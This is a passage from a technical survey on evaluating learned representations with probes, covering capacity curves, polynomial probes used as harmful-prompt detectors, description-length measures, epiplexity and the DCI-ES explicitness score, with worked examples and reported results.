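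A decision tree shows how optimisation can fail on XOR. Most tree-building methods add one question at a time, choosing the one with the largest immediate gain. Asking about A alone leaves Y at 50/50, and so does asking about B. A method that requires an improvement from every question therefore stops before asking any, and the measured gain at depth 2 is 0 instead of 1 bit.

One remedy is to start the larger probe from the smaller one's weights. Another is to plot, at each capacity, the probe with the lowest validation loss of any at that capacity or below, which is legitimate because the larger family contains the smaller probe. *Pareto Probing* does something similar by keeping only probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. Selecting probes this way makes the curve look smoother than the raw results, so it helps to show the discarded points too.

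### Polynomial probes

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built nesting into the probe itself. They wanted a monitor that uses little compute to detect harmful requests to a language model and that an operator can strengthen when necessary. Their probe is a polynomial in the model's activations. At degree 1 it is an ordinary linear probe. Degree 2 adds products of two activations, and so on up to degree 5.

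With 4,096 activations, a full set of weights would have 16.8 million entries at degree 2 and 69 billion at degree 3. The study avoids this by writing the term of degree k as

Σ λᵣ (z·uᵣ)ᵏ, summed over r = 1 to 64

where z is the vector of activations, each uᵣ is a direction that the probe learns and each λᵣ is a single weight. For 4,096 activations, this takes only 262,208 weights per degree.

Oldfield and colleagues first trained the linear probe, then froze it and trained the degree-2 term on top, and added each higher-degree term the same way. Setting all the λᵣ of a new term to zero recovers the previous probe, so each probe includes the one before it as a special case. When they trained the whole polynomial at once and then cut off its higher terms, the shortened probes did not work reliably.

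Freezing the earlier stages can lower the gain, as the XOR bits show. The best linear stage gives a score of 0 everywhere, which is a forecast of 50%. At the input (0,0), every later term is also 0, so the forecast there stays at 50% however high the degree. That input makes up a quarter of the cases, so the gain levels off at 0.75 bits, while a polynomial of degree 2 with all its coefficients fitted together would gain the full bit. Letting each stage adjust the constant would solve the problem in this example.

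Oldfield and colleagues tested the probes on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. The table gives averages over five seeds. The validation prompts are a random fifth of the original training set, and the test set is separate.

| Language model | Validation, degree 1 | Validation, degree 5 | Test, degree 1 | Test, degree 5 |
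|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

Extra capacity helps in every row, but how much depends on the data. For Qwen, going from degree 1 to degree 5 adds 1.85 points on the validation prompts but only 0.04 on the test prompts, so most of what the higher-degree terms learned evidently did not carry over. All the probes also lose 9 to 13 points from validation to test, far more than any of them gains from extra capacity.

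The study reports that neither its polynomials nor the neural networks it compares them with improve reliably at every step. Nesting guarantees only that the best attainable value of the training objective, here the log loss, gets no worse. The study plots F1 on new prompts, which can still fall. F1 can also be high for a monitor that has no information. If half the prompts are harmful, a monitor that flags every prompt scores 67%, so a score of 88% is only 21 points above that baseline.

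The polynomial can also stop early on prompts where its prediction is already confident. On Gemma, stopping early often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. The extra capacity therefore seems to matter for only a small share of prompts, and the average curve doesn't show this.

### Choosing the ceiling

To put targets with different entropies on one scale, researchers divide the gain by the largest gain that they consider attainable:

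normalised gain = (L₀ − L(c)) / (L₀ − L*)

If the input determines the target, as in the XOR example, the ceiling loss L* is 0. If the target is partly random, no predictor can reach 0, so L* should be H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains when the whole input is known. In Nikolaou's digit task, H(Y|X) is 0.595 bits and the baseline is 1 bit. A perfect representation therefore scores 1 on the normalised scale when L* is 0.595, but would score only 0.405 if L* were set to 0.

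On real data nobody knows H(Y|X), so researchers can use in its place the lowest loss that any probe has reached from any of the representations or from the raw input. A better probe may later push a curve above 1, and the normalised values then need recalculating, so reporting the gains in bits as well is useful. Using each representation's own lowest loss would make the heights impossible to compare, because every curve would rise to 1 and, in the XOR example, the noisy copy would look as complete as the two bits.

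Another option is to let the ceiling vary with capacity, and divide the gain from the representation by the gain that the same probe family gets from the raw input:

I_V(Z→Y) / I_V(X→Y)

This ratio is undefined when the probe gains nothing from the raw input, even though the probe has the same strength in both cases. In the XOR example, the raw input is the two bits, and the linear probe gains nothing from them, so the ratio for the noisy copy is 0.531/0. In an experiment, the denominator would be a small estimation error, perhaps 0.003 bits, and the ratio would be a meaningless number such as 177. Once the probe can use the product, the ratios are 1 for the two bits, 0.531 for the noisy copy and 0 for the noise.

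The ratio can also exceed 1 when it is well defined. Suppose the raw input contains, besides A and B, a poor copy of Y that is wrong 30% of the time. A linear probe gains 0.119 bits from this input and 0.531 bits from the representation, a noisy copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time, so the ratio is 4.5. Once the probe can use the product of A and B, it gains the full bit from the raw input and the ratio drops to 0.531. A plot of the ratio would show this steep fall even though the gain from the representation hasn't changed. A ratio above 1 doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because computation can make information more usable, as decryption does.

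To measure how much the network's processing has helped a probe of a given strength, it is safer to use the difference between the two gains than their ratio. In the original XOR example, the difference is +0.531 bits for the linear probe and −0.469 bits for the probe with the product. Plotting the raw input as its own curve, as Eastwood and colleagues did with pixels, shows the same thing without division. For text, the researcher also has to choose how to encode the raw input as numbers, and the linear probe's score depends on that choice.

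### Reading the shape

The height of the curve at a given capacity is the amount of information about the target that a probe of that capacity recovered after training on the available data. Apart from sampling error, the representation holds at least that much information, but the height does not show which features the probe used. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They trained neural-network probes of increasing capacity on an early layer to predict the fraction of the task remaining, using either true or shuffled labels. They found a large gap between the results for true and shuffled labels, even with the largest probes.

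Any recoverable target would produce such a gap on held-out data, although Bhardwaj and colleagues take it as a sign that progress is a meaningful property of the layer. They learned more by changing the instruction. Their linear probe on this layer had an R² of 0.95, but its estimate of progress barely changed when the instruction named a different object. The estimate probably depended on the images and not on which task the robot was supposed to do.

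The capacity at which the gain begins shows how much computation the probe needs to predict the target. For the two XOR bits, the gain begins when the probe can multiply two numbers. If Y instead records whether an odd number of six fair bits are 1, polynomial probes gain nothing until degree 6. A researcher who stopped at degree 5 would see a flat line at zero, even though the representation determines the target. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise treats a probe's failure as poor evidence that information is absent. The starting point also depends on how the researcher expresses the target, as when the Othello labels changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours".

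The curve's steepness is less informative because it depends on the horizontal scale. Each doubling of the number of random features covers the same distance on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the step from 65,536 to 131,072 takes up half the plot. A statement such as "the gain begins between 64 and 128 features" holds on either axis.

A plateau means that more capacity of this kind has stopped helping. For curves over the amount of training data, Mohr and van Rijn distinguish the final plateau from intermediate ones, after which performance improves again. Curves over capacity can also have intermediate plateaus. If a representation holds both XOR bits and the noisy copy, a linear probe of any norm is limited to 0.531 bits, but the gain jumps to 1 bit once the probe can multiply its inputs. A researcher who varied only the norm of a linear probe would mistake 0.531 bits for the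 final plateau.

Too little training data can also flatten a curve. Trying a different kind of probe tests whether the probe family caused the plateau, and adding training examples tests whether the shortage of data did. If the curve still levels off below the ceiling after both changes, the representation is more likely to have lost part of the target. The curve would look the same, however, if the representation kept that part in a form as hard to recover as an encrypted message.

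Two curves cross when the better representation depends on the probe. The noisy copy is better than the two bits by 0.531 bits for a linear probe, but worse by 0.469 bits once the product is available. Eastwood and colleagues created the same situation by adding a little noise to the true factors. In all six of their plots, covering two datasets and three kinds of probe, this representation did well at low capacity and others overtook it at higher capacity. *Pareto Probing* reports a crossing on English parts of speech, where one-hot vectors were best for probes with a small norm and the language model ALBERT was best for probes with a large norm.

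Crossings on real data are often small enough to be noise. To show that two curves cross, a researcher needs one capacity where the first representation is ahead and another where it is behind, with the interval for the difference excluding zero at both.

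## Using training data and description length in place of probe size

A good representation can also reduce the number of labelled examples a probe needs. Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder, for instance, fell much further behind the trained one when the probe had only 1% of the labels. A curve over data extends this comparison to every sample size. The researcher fixes the probe and its training procedure and plots the loss on new examples against n, the number of training examples.

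The loss depends on both the probe's capacity and the number of training examples, n. A curve over capacity holds n fixed and is meant to show how well the best probe in each family could do, so a shortage of data distorts it. A curve over data varies n at a fixed capacity, and it deliberately includes the loss after only a few examples. That loss can be above the no-information baseline, because a probe trained on so little data is often confidently wrong. As n grows, the loss approaches H_V(Y|Z), the value used to define V-information, if training finds the best probe in the family.

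Curves over data can cross too. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. The input is a string of random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. They compare the raw bits with a noisy copy of the label.

Suppose there are 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A probe that knows this error rate has a constant loss of 0.469 bits on the copy, however many examples it sees. On the raw bits, each labelled example gives the probe one linear equation about which bits are in the selection. Once it has 100 independent equations, it can solve for the selection and make no further errors. With 110 random examples, the chance of having enough equations is over 99.9%. Before about 100 examples, a probe on the raw bits can only guess on almost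 every new input, so the copy is better until then and the raw bits are better afterwards.

The number of examples a probe needs to learn a rule depends on what the probe assumes. A probe that considers only rules of the right form can learn the rule from few examples, but a polynomial probe whose degree is too low cannot learn it from any number of examples.

### The online code

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the quality of a probe's predictions and the effort of learning them in one number. They imagine that Alice has a dataset of representations and labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With the online code, they proceed as follows:

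1. They agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure, and on how to divide the dataset into blocks.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels with a uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
3. Both train the probe on the labels that Bob now has. They use the same seed and the same data, so they get identical probes.
4. Alice uses the probe's forecasts to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
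5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 with ever more data until Bob has every label.

If t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, S the number of blocks and pᵢ the probe trained on the first i blocks, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1, given their representations), summed over i = 1 to S−1

Voita and Titov end the blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the dataset. The online code length, summed over these blocks, approximates the area under the curve of loss against data. Alice never sends the probe's weights, but the effort of learning them adds to the code length because probes trained on little data encode the early labels. Subtracting the final probe's loss on the whole dataset from the online code length isolates this effort.

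In the 100-bit example, suppose Alice and Bob retrain after every label. Each label that the earlier ones don't determine takes 1 bit, and the rest take none, so the total never exceeds 100 bits. Alice could instead send the hidden selection itself, using 1 bit per position or 100 bits in total, and Bob could then work out every label. This is a two-part code, which describes the model and then the data.

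### The variational code

A two-part code for a neural probe would be wasteful if Alice sent every weight at full precision. With the variational code, she instead describes a probability distribution β over the weights, relative to a distribution α that she and Bob agreed on beforehand:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|zᵢ)], with weights θ drawn from β

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. A weight takes few bits if the probe works over a wide range of its values, because Alice can then describe it imprecisely. The other term is the number of bits needed to describe the labels. Minimising the sum also removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels, so training also determines the size of the probe.

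### Results on random labels and random networks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real part-of-speech tags with a control task that gives each distinct word a random tag. They used ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives code lengths in kilobits. A uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags | Variational code, real tags | Variational code, random tags |
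|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, the accuracies for the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. The pruned probe for the real tags is also smaller, with 55 and 35 units left in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

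At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the random tags even though their code is longer. Voita and Titov found the same in eight of ten probe settings. The difference in accuracy is real, because a word's identity determines its random tag but not always its real one, although Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" in these cases. Code length instead measures how much the probe had to learn.

Random tags also have a minimum description length that no representation can reduce. The first time a word appears, its vector contains no information about its randomly drawn tag. In a text with 40,000 distinct words and 4 bits of entropy per tag, encoding the tags for these first appearances would take about 160 kilobits. Part of the gap between the two tasks therefore comes from the control task itself.

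Comparing layers on the same labels avoids this problem. Layers 1 and 2 are so close in accuracy on the real tags that their order depends on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 leads by 97.48% to 97.31%, and with another, layer 2 leads by 97.48% to 97.38%. But layer 1 has the shorter code with all five seeds.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that has random weights above the word vectors. On part-of-speech tags from a different dataset, the trained network's first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with an online code of 192 kilobits, and the random network's first layer reached 95.7% with 294 kilobits. The word vectors alone took 462 kilobits. Voita and Titov divide the uniform code's length by each online code's length and conclude from these ratios that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. In kilobits, however, the random network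 saves 168 over the word vectors and the trained network saves 270, so the random network achieves 62% of the trained network's saving. The two comparisons differ because the ratio magnifies differences between codes that are already short.

The online and variational codes mostly agree. Voita and Titov take this as evidence that needing little data and needing a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity. One exception is coreference, which involves deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For the second layer, the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code is shorter for the random network (54.3 against 56.8).

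### The loss-data framework

Whitney and colleagues place several measures on one plot of loss against data. Write L(n) for a probe's expected loss on new examples after training on n examples. Then

validation loss = L(n)

mutual information = H(Y) − lim L(n), as n → ∞

description length = Σ L(i), summed over i = 1 to n

A probe's validation loss is a single point on the curve of loss against training set size, although researchers often report accuracy instead. Mutual information depends on the limit of the curve as the training set grows, for a probe flexible enough to represent any function. Description length is the area under the curve up to n training examples.

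Validation loss and description length can therefore rank representations differently at different sample sizes. Description length also grows without limit if the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label. To avoid both problems, Whitney and colleagues ask the user to choose a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved. They define surplus description length (SDL) and ε sample complexity (εSC):

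SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1 to ∞

εSC(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

SDL is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε, and εSC is the number of examples at which the curve reaches that line. Both are infinite if the curve never reaches the line. The table shows the measures for the example with 100 bits.

| Measure | Noisy copy | Raw bits |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 50 examples | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bit |
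| Validation loss, 150 examples | 0.47 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Description length, 150 examples | 70 bits | 100 bits |
| Description length, 1,000 examples | 469 bits | 100 bits |
| SDL, ε = 0.5 bits | 0 | about 50 bits |
| SDL, ε = 0.1 bits | infinite | about 90 bits |
| εSC, ε = 0.1 bits | never reached | 103 examples |

With 150 examples, the raw bits already allow perfect predictions, but the copy still has the shorter description length because the measure also counts the early errors. The raw bits have the shorter description length only after about 213 examples. SDL doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but its ranking depends on the tolerance ε. The copy is better at 0.5 bits and the raw bits are better at 0.1. The advantage of SDL is that the user has to state this choice.

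Whitney and colleagues found similar reversals on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared raw pixels, features from a network trained on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, and the compressed code of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to reconstruct its input. The table gives losses and description lengths in nats, with ε = 0.1.

| Measure | CIFAR features | Raw pixels | VAE code |
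|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss, 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, 60 examples | 122.8 | 147.3 | 93.8 |
| Validation loss, 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| SDL | 261 | 1,837 | over 1,705 |
| εSC | 3,395 | 31,936 | over 31,936 |

The VAE code is best with 60 examples, and the CIFAR features are best with 31,936. A uniform guess among ten digits takes 2.30 nats per label, or 138 for 60 labels, so the early probes on raw pixels did worse than guessing. With 60 examples, no representation had reached the tolerance, so both new measures gave only lower bounds. With 31,936 examples, the VAE code still had not reached it, so its SDL is still only a lower bound and can't be ranked against the pixels' SDL.

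The same happened with part-of-speech tags and ELMo. With 461 labels, the word vectors had the shortest description length, at 885 nats compared with 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had a much shorter description length than the word vectors, at 52,649 nats compared with 92,403. Layers 1 and 2 ended with validation losses of 0.08 and 0.09, but their SDLs were 2,765 and 7,070. Both losses are close to the tolerance of 0.1. Layer 2 might not have met a slightly stricter tolerance, which would have made its SDL infinite, so the ratio between the two SDLs is not very informative on its own.

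For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. Their estimates assume that more data never makes the probe worse. The estimates also depend on which probe the researcher picks, and Whitney and colleagues suggest that future work could combine several probes.

### Letting the probe change as data accumulates

*Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) uses description length to evaluate representations from image networks. A linear probe often predicts best after a few examples, but a larger probe overtakes it later, so the method trains probes of several sizes side by side and lets the code switch between them.

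For each example, the method takes a weighted average of the probes' forecasts, and the code length grows by the negative log of the probability that this average gives the true label. The method then raises the weights of the probes that predicted the label well and trains every probe on the example. To allow for switching, it assumes that the best probe is redrawn at random from the list with probability (m − 1)/t at example t. The researcher chooses m, and a larger m makes switches more probable.

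Suppose a small probe has a loss of 0.6 bits on each of 2,000 labels, while a large one has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first 1,000 and 0.3 bits on each of the rest. The small probe's code takes 1,200 bits and the large one's takes 1,300. An average that assumes one probe is best throughout takes about 1,201 bits, and it still gives nearly all the weight to the small probe at the end, although the large one has had the lower loss for 1,000 labels. Switching from the small probe to the large one halfway takes 900 bits, plus fewer than 20 for the uncertainty about when to switch (with m = 2). This total approximates the area under the curve that follows the lowest probe loss at each sample size.

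Li, Bornschein and Hutter prove that not knowing the best sequence of probes adds code length that grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. They note that the proof covers simpler models than neural networks and assumes the best-fitting weights at every step, which ordinary neural-network training doesn't find. The order of the examples also affects the code length, though they report that this caused little trouble in practice.

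They tested the method on the 19 image datasets of the VTAB benchmark, with a linear probe and networks of one to seven hidden layers. The probe it selected depended mostly on the dataset. For naming objects in Caltech101 pictures, it selected a linear probe or one with one hidden layer for every representation. For estimating distance in KITTI driving scenes, it selected networks with three to seven hidden layers.

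The method changed the ranking of representations less convincingly. Among six pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images came third under linear probes, fifth under the best multilayer probe and sixth by description length. But the differences among the networks ranked third to sixth were not statistically significant under any method.

The curves over data also show when other methods overtake probing a frozen representation. On ImageNet, the photographs used to pretrain the networks, retraining the whole network overtook probing the frozen one only after about 800,000 examples. On PatchCamelyon, a set of medical images, a network trained from scratch overtook the linear probe after 150,000.

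### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use description length to measure how much a learner with limited computing time can learn from a dataset. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, S_T, and the remaining cost of the data is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. A conditional version covers programs that predict labels from inputs. If the inputs are a representation, the program plays the part of the probe, and the two quantities correspond to the model and data parts of a two-part code.

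The time limit changes what counts as random. A pseudorandom generator expands a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The string's Shannon entropy is at most the length of the seed, but for a time-limited observer its entropy is close to its full length. Its epiplexity is close to zero because the observer can learn almost nothing from it.

Finzi and colleagues illustrated this with cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps. With rule 15, the model learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30, it made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity low. With rule 54, it kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high. Low epiplexity can therefore mean either that the target is easy to predict or that the model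 cannot learn to predict it, and only the entropy distinguishes the two cases.

V-information also accounts for the observer's limits, but Finzi and colleagues object that it can limit the time needed to run a predictor without limiting the time needed to find it, so the best predictor in the family may be one that nobody could train. Their own limit covers both the time to find the predictor and the time to run it. The total, S_T + H_T, never rises as T grows, just as the best attainable loss never rises as nested probe families get larger. Epiplexity alone can rise or fall. In another experiment with rule 54, it rose with computing power until the model could simulate the automaton step by step, then dropped abruptly because the simulation is a short program.

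Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, the same subtraction that isolates the model's description length in the online code. This estimate resembles SDL with the final loss as the tolerance. Whitney and colleagues prefer a small area because a good representation leaves little to learn about a known task, whereas Finzi and colleagues prefer a large one because learning more from a dataset may help a model with tasks that nobody has specified yet.

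A chess experiment supports this second idea. Finzi and colleagues trained models on games written with either the moves or the final board first. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first model solved puzzles about as well as the other and was much better at judging who was ahead. This is one comparison, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be relevant to a particular task.

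They also acknowledge that the simpler estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not a bound, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit. A stricter estimate comes from training a student network on samples from a teacher network and adding up the divergence between their predictions. This gives an explicit code with a known running time, but it is typically 2 to 10 times slower to compute. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger than the stricter one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

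Later work has further changed how epiplexity is estimated. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) replaces the final loss with the current training loss, so that researchers can select data during training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) examines a method that trains representations with an approximation to epiplexity, in which the observer is a fixed nonlinear map followed by a linear probe. It finds that how well this observer can predict a representation may not match how useful the representation is to a later learner. This is evidence against using the approximation to measure usefulness, but not against the definition of epiplexity.

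## Reducing a curve to a number: explicitness, Pareto hypervolume and thresholds

Description length reduces a curve over training data to one number. Researchers have done the same with curves over probe capacity so that they can rank dozens of representations. Some summaries measure how quickly the loss falls to its lowest point. Others average the probes' results over the range of capacities, or give the smallest capacity that reaches a chosen score. These summaries often rank the same two representations in opposite orders.

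### Explicitness

Eastwood and colleagues call their summary explicitness, or ease of use. It measures how much capacity a probe needs before it reaches its lowest loss. It is one of the five DCI-ES scores, which rate how well a representation recovers the factors behind the data, such as the object's colour and the camera's height in their photographs. Informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error of a probe strong enough to extract everything available. Disentanglement is high if each number in the representation helps to predict only one factor, and completeness is high if only one number helps to predict each factor. Size compares the number of factors with the length of the representation.

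The calculation starts from the lowest loss on the representation's own curve. Let A be the area between the curve and a horizontal line at that loss, from the smallest capacity up to the capacity where the lowest loss occurs, with straight lines joining the measured points. Then

E = 1 − A / [½ · (c_max − c_min) · (L₀ − L*)]

Here c_min and c_max are the smallest and largest capacities, L₀ is the baseline loss and L* is the best loss that the researcher considers possible, often 0. The denominator is the area of a triangle, and it equals A when the loss falls in a straight line from L₀ at the smallest capacity to L* at the largest, so such a curve has an explicitness of 0. A curve that reaches L* sooner scores above 0. The score is 1 if the smallest probe already has the lowest loss. It approaches −1 if the loss stays at the baseline until just before the largest capacity.

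Suppose the losses are 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 at capacities 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a baseline of 1 and a best possible loss of 0. The lowest loss is 0.1, and the curve first reaches it at capacity 2. Between capacities 0 and 1 the average loss is 0.6, which is 0.5 above the lowest. Between capacities 1 and 2 the average is 0.25, which is 0.15 above it. The area A is therefore 0.65 and the triangle's area is ½ · 3 · 1 = 1.5, so

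E = 1 − 0.65/1.5 ≈ 0.57

### High explicitness without information

A representation that contains no information about the target also gets the best possible score. Its loss equals the baseline at every capacity, so it reaches its lowest loss at the smallest capacity, which makes A 0 and E 1. The formula measures the loss relative to the curve's own minimum, and a flat curve is at its minimum everywhere, even if its loss is high.

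*LatentVerse* (2026), a tool for comparing representations, provides test cases with both kinds of flat curve. Its probes ranged from a linear one to a five-layer neural network. For one set of labels, the linear probe was always right. For an uninformative representation, every probe stayed close to random guessing. Apart from noise, explicitness would be 1 in both cases. It would be lower in a third case, where accuracy rose from 11% with the linear probe to 44% with the largest, although that representation clearly contains more information than the uninformative one.

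*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any score for how well a representation recovers the underlying factors should be about 0 when the representation is random numbers unrelated to the data. The paper does not test this version of explicitness, but the formula fails the requirement. The paper does find a related fault in the disentanglement score, which ignores missing factors and so can be perfect even when a representation has lost nine of ten.

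The problem affects real comparisons too. Eastwood and colleagues used neural-network probes to measure autoencoders of several sizes on the robot-arm photographs, which have seven factors. An autoencoder that encoded each photograph in 5 numbers had an explicitness of 0.74 and an informativeness of 0.75. One that used 10 numbers had a slightly lower explicitness, 0.72, but an informativeness of 0.99. Someone who saw only the explicitness scores would choose the smaller autoencoder, which has lost much of the information.

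Eastwood and colleagues designed explicitness to accompany informativeness. They show that if both are 1 and the smallest probe is linear, an invertible linear map relates the factors to the representation. Explicitness alone does not support this conclusion. Surplus description length avoids this problem because it is infinite for a representation that never reaches the chosen tolerance.

Explicitness could also be computed against a common reference, by replacing the curve's own lowest loss with L* and measuring the area over the whole range of capacities. A representation with no information would then score −1, one that is perfect even at the lowest capacity would score +1, and the example above would score 0.37. However, this version no longer separates how much information there is from how easily a probe can use it, which was the purpose of having two scores.

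Other papers use "explicitness" for different quantities. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) bases its version on the V-information that a linear probe extracts, so a representation with no information would score no better than a prediction made without it. This version covers only one point on the capacity curve and does not measure how much a stronger probe could gain.

In the review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), explicitness is 1 minus six times a regression's mean squared error. If a factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1, random guesses from the same range have a mean squared error of 1/6 and score 0. But always guessing ½ halves the error to 1/12 and scores 0.5 without using the representation, so the no-information baseline is 0.5, not 0.

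### What explicitness predicts

Besides the robot-arm photographs, Eastwood and colleagues used Cars3D, about 17,500 rendered images of cars that vary in camera elevation, viewing angle and car type. They tested the true factors with a little noise added, a linear mixture of the factors, raw pixels, and the outputs of several networks. The table gives results for the robot arm. The β-VAE is a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE) designed to separate the factors better.

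| Representation | Informativeness, neural network | Explicitness, neural network | Explicitness, random features | Explicitness, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factors | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linear mixture of factors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Network pretrained on photographs | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
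| Raw pixels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The noisy factors are the least informative representation in the table but have almost perfect explicitness. More capacity can't remove the noise, so their curve is nearly flat, and raw pixels overtake them as capacity grows. On Cars3D, though, pixels ended with higher informativeness only with neural networks (0.95 against 0.92), and with lower informativeness with random features and forests.

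Explicitness also depends on the kind of probe, so a score is incomplete without the probe family. The linear mixture scores 1.0 with neural networks but 0.72 with forests, which can't undo the mixing in one step. Pixels score almost the same with neural networks and forests but only 0.44 with random features.

To test whether explicitness is useful in practice, Eastwood and colleagues compared it with performance on 14 new tasks. In seven, a probe predicted a random weighted sum of the factors, and in the other seven it predicted whether a factor was above its median. They tested 30 representations (three types of autoencoder, two sizes and five random seeds) and used only low-capacity probes on the new tasks. The correlation between explicitness and average performance was 0.96 with linear probes and 0.88 with shallow forests. For informativeness, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.40.

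These correlations are high partly because the tasks resemble the measurement. If a linear probe can easily predict each factor, it can easily predict a weighted sum of them, and the explicitness calculation already includes the linear probe's loss on each factor. That loss alone is the obvious baseline and needs no curve, but the published comparison doesn't include it. The 30 representations also form only six groups, and those within a group differ only by random seed. Larger autoencoders tend to be more explicit, so the difference between sizes 10 and 50 may account for much of the correlation.

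The result for forests also depends on the type of correlation. Under rank correlation, which compares only the order of the representations, disentanglement predicts performance slightly better than explicitness does (0.81 versus 0.78). With neural networks, explicitness is still a much better predictor than disentanglement (0.94 versus 0.12).

Explicitness may be a poor indicator of whether someone can control a network through its representation. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied DCI-ES to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a longer list of features, only some of which are active at a time. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high, but completeness was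 low because several features often encoded the same concept.

Mueller and colleagues expected that changing the main feature for a concept would affect only that concept. To test this, they increased the feature and measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer. They then divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others. For the three types of autoencoder in their table, the average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so a feature typically affected the other concepts more, in total, than its own. Informativeness was high, so the high explicitness was not an artefact of missing information. Even so, being able to read a concept easily did not make it possible to control that concept selectively.

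### How the capacity axis changes the score

Explicitness depends on the scale of the horizontal axis because it is calculated from areas. In the example with an explicitness of 0.57, suppose capacities 0 to 3 stand for probes with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 parameters, so the axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, the three intervals have widths of 90, 900 and 9,000. The area becomes 0.5 · 90 + 0.15 · 900 = 180 and the triangle's area becomes 4,995, so explicitness rises to 0.96 even though the representation and the probes are the same.

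A linear axis can also hide large differences between curves. If the losses were 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 instead, explicitness would be 0.33 on the logarithmic axis and 0.94 on the linear one. The difference in explicitness between the two curves is 0.23 on the logarithmic axis but only about 0.02 on the linear one, because the last interval takes up 90% of the linear axis and both curves have levelled off there.

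Eastwood and colleagues calculated their scores on both scales. The ranking stayed essentially the same except for raw pixels with neural-network probes. This supports comparing ranks within a study more than scores between studies.

Explicitness also depends on the range of capacities tested. If the researcher in the first example also tests capacities 4, 5 and 6, and the loss stays at 0.1, the area is still 0.65 but the triangle's area doubles to 3, so explicitness rises from 0.57 to 0.78.

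### Pareto hypervolume

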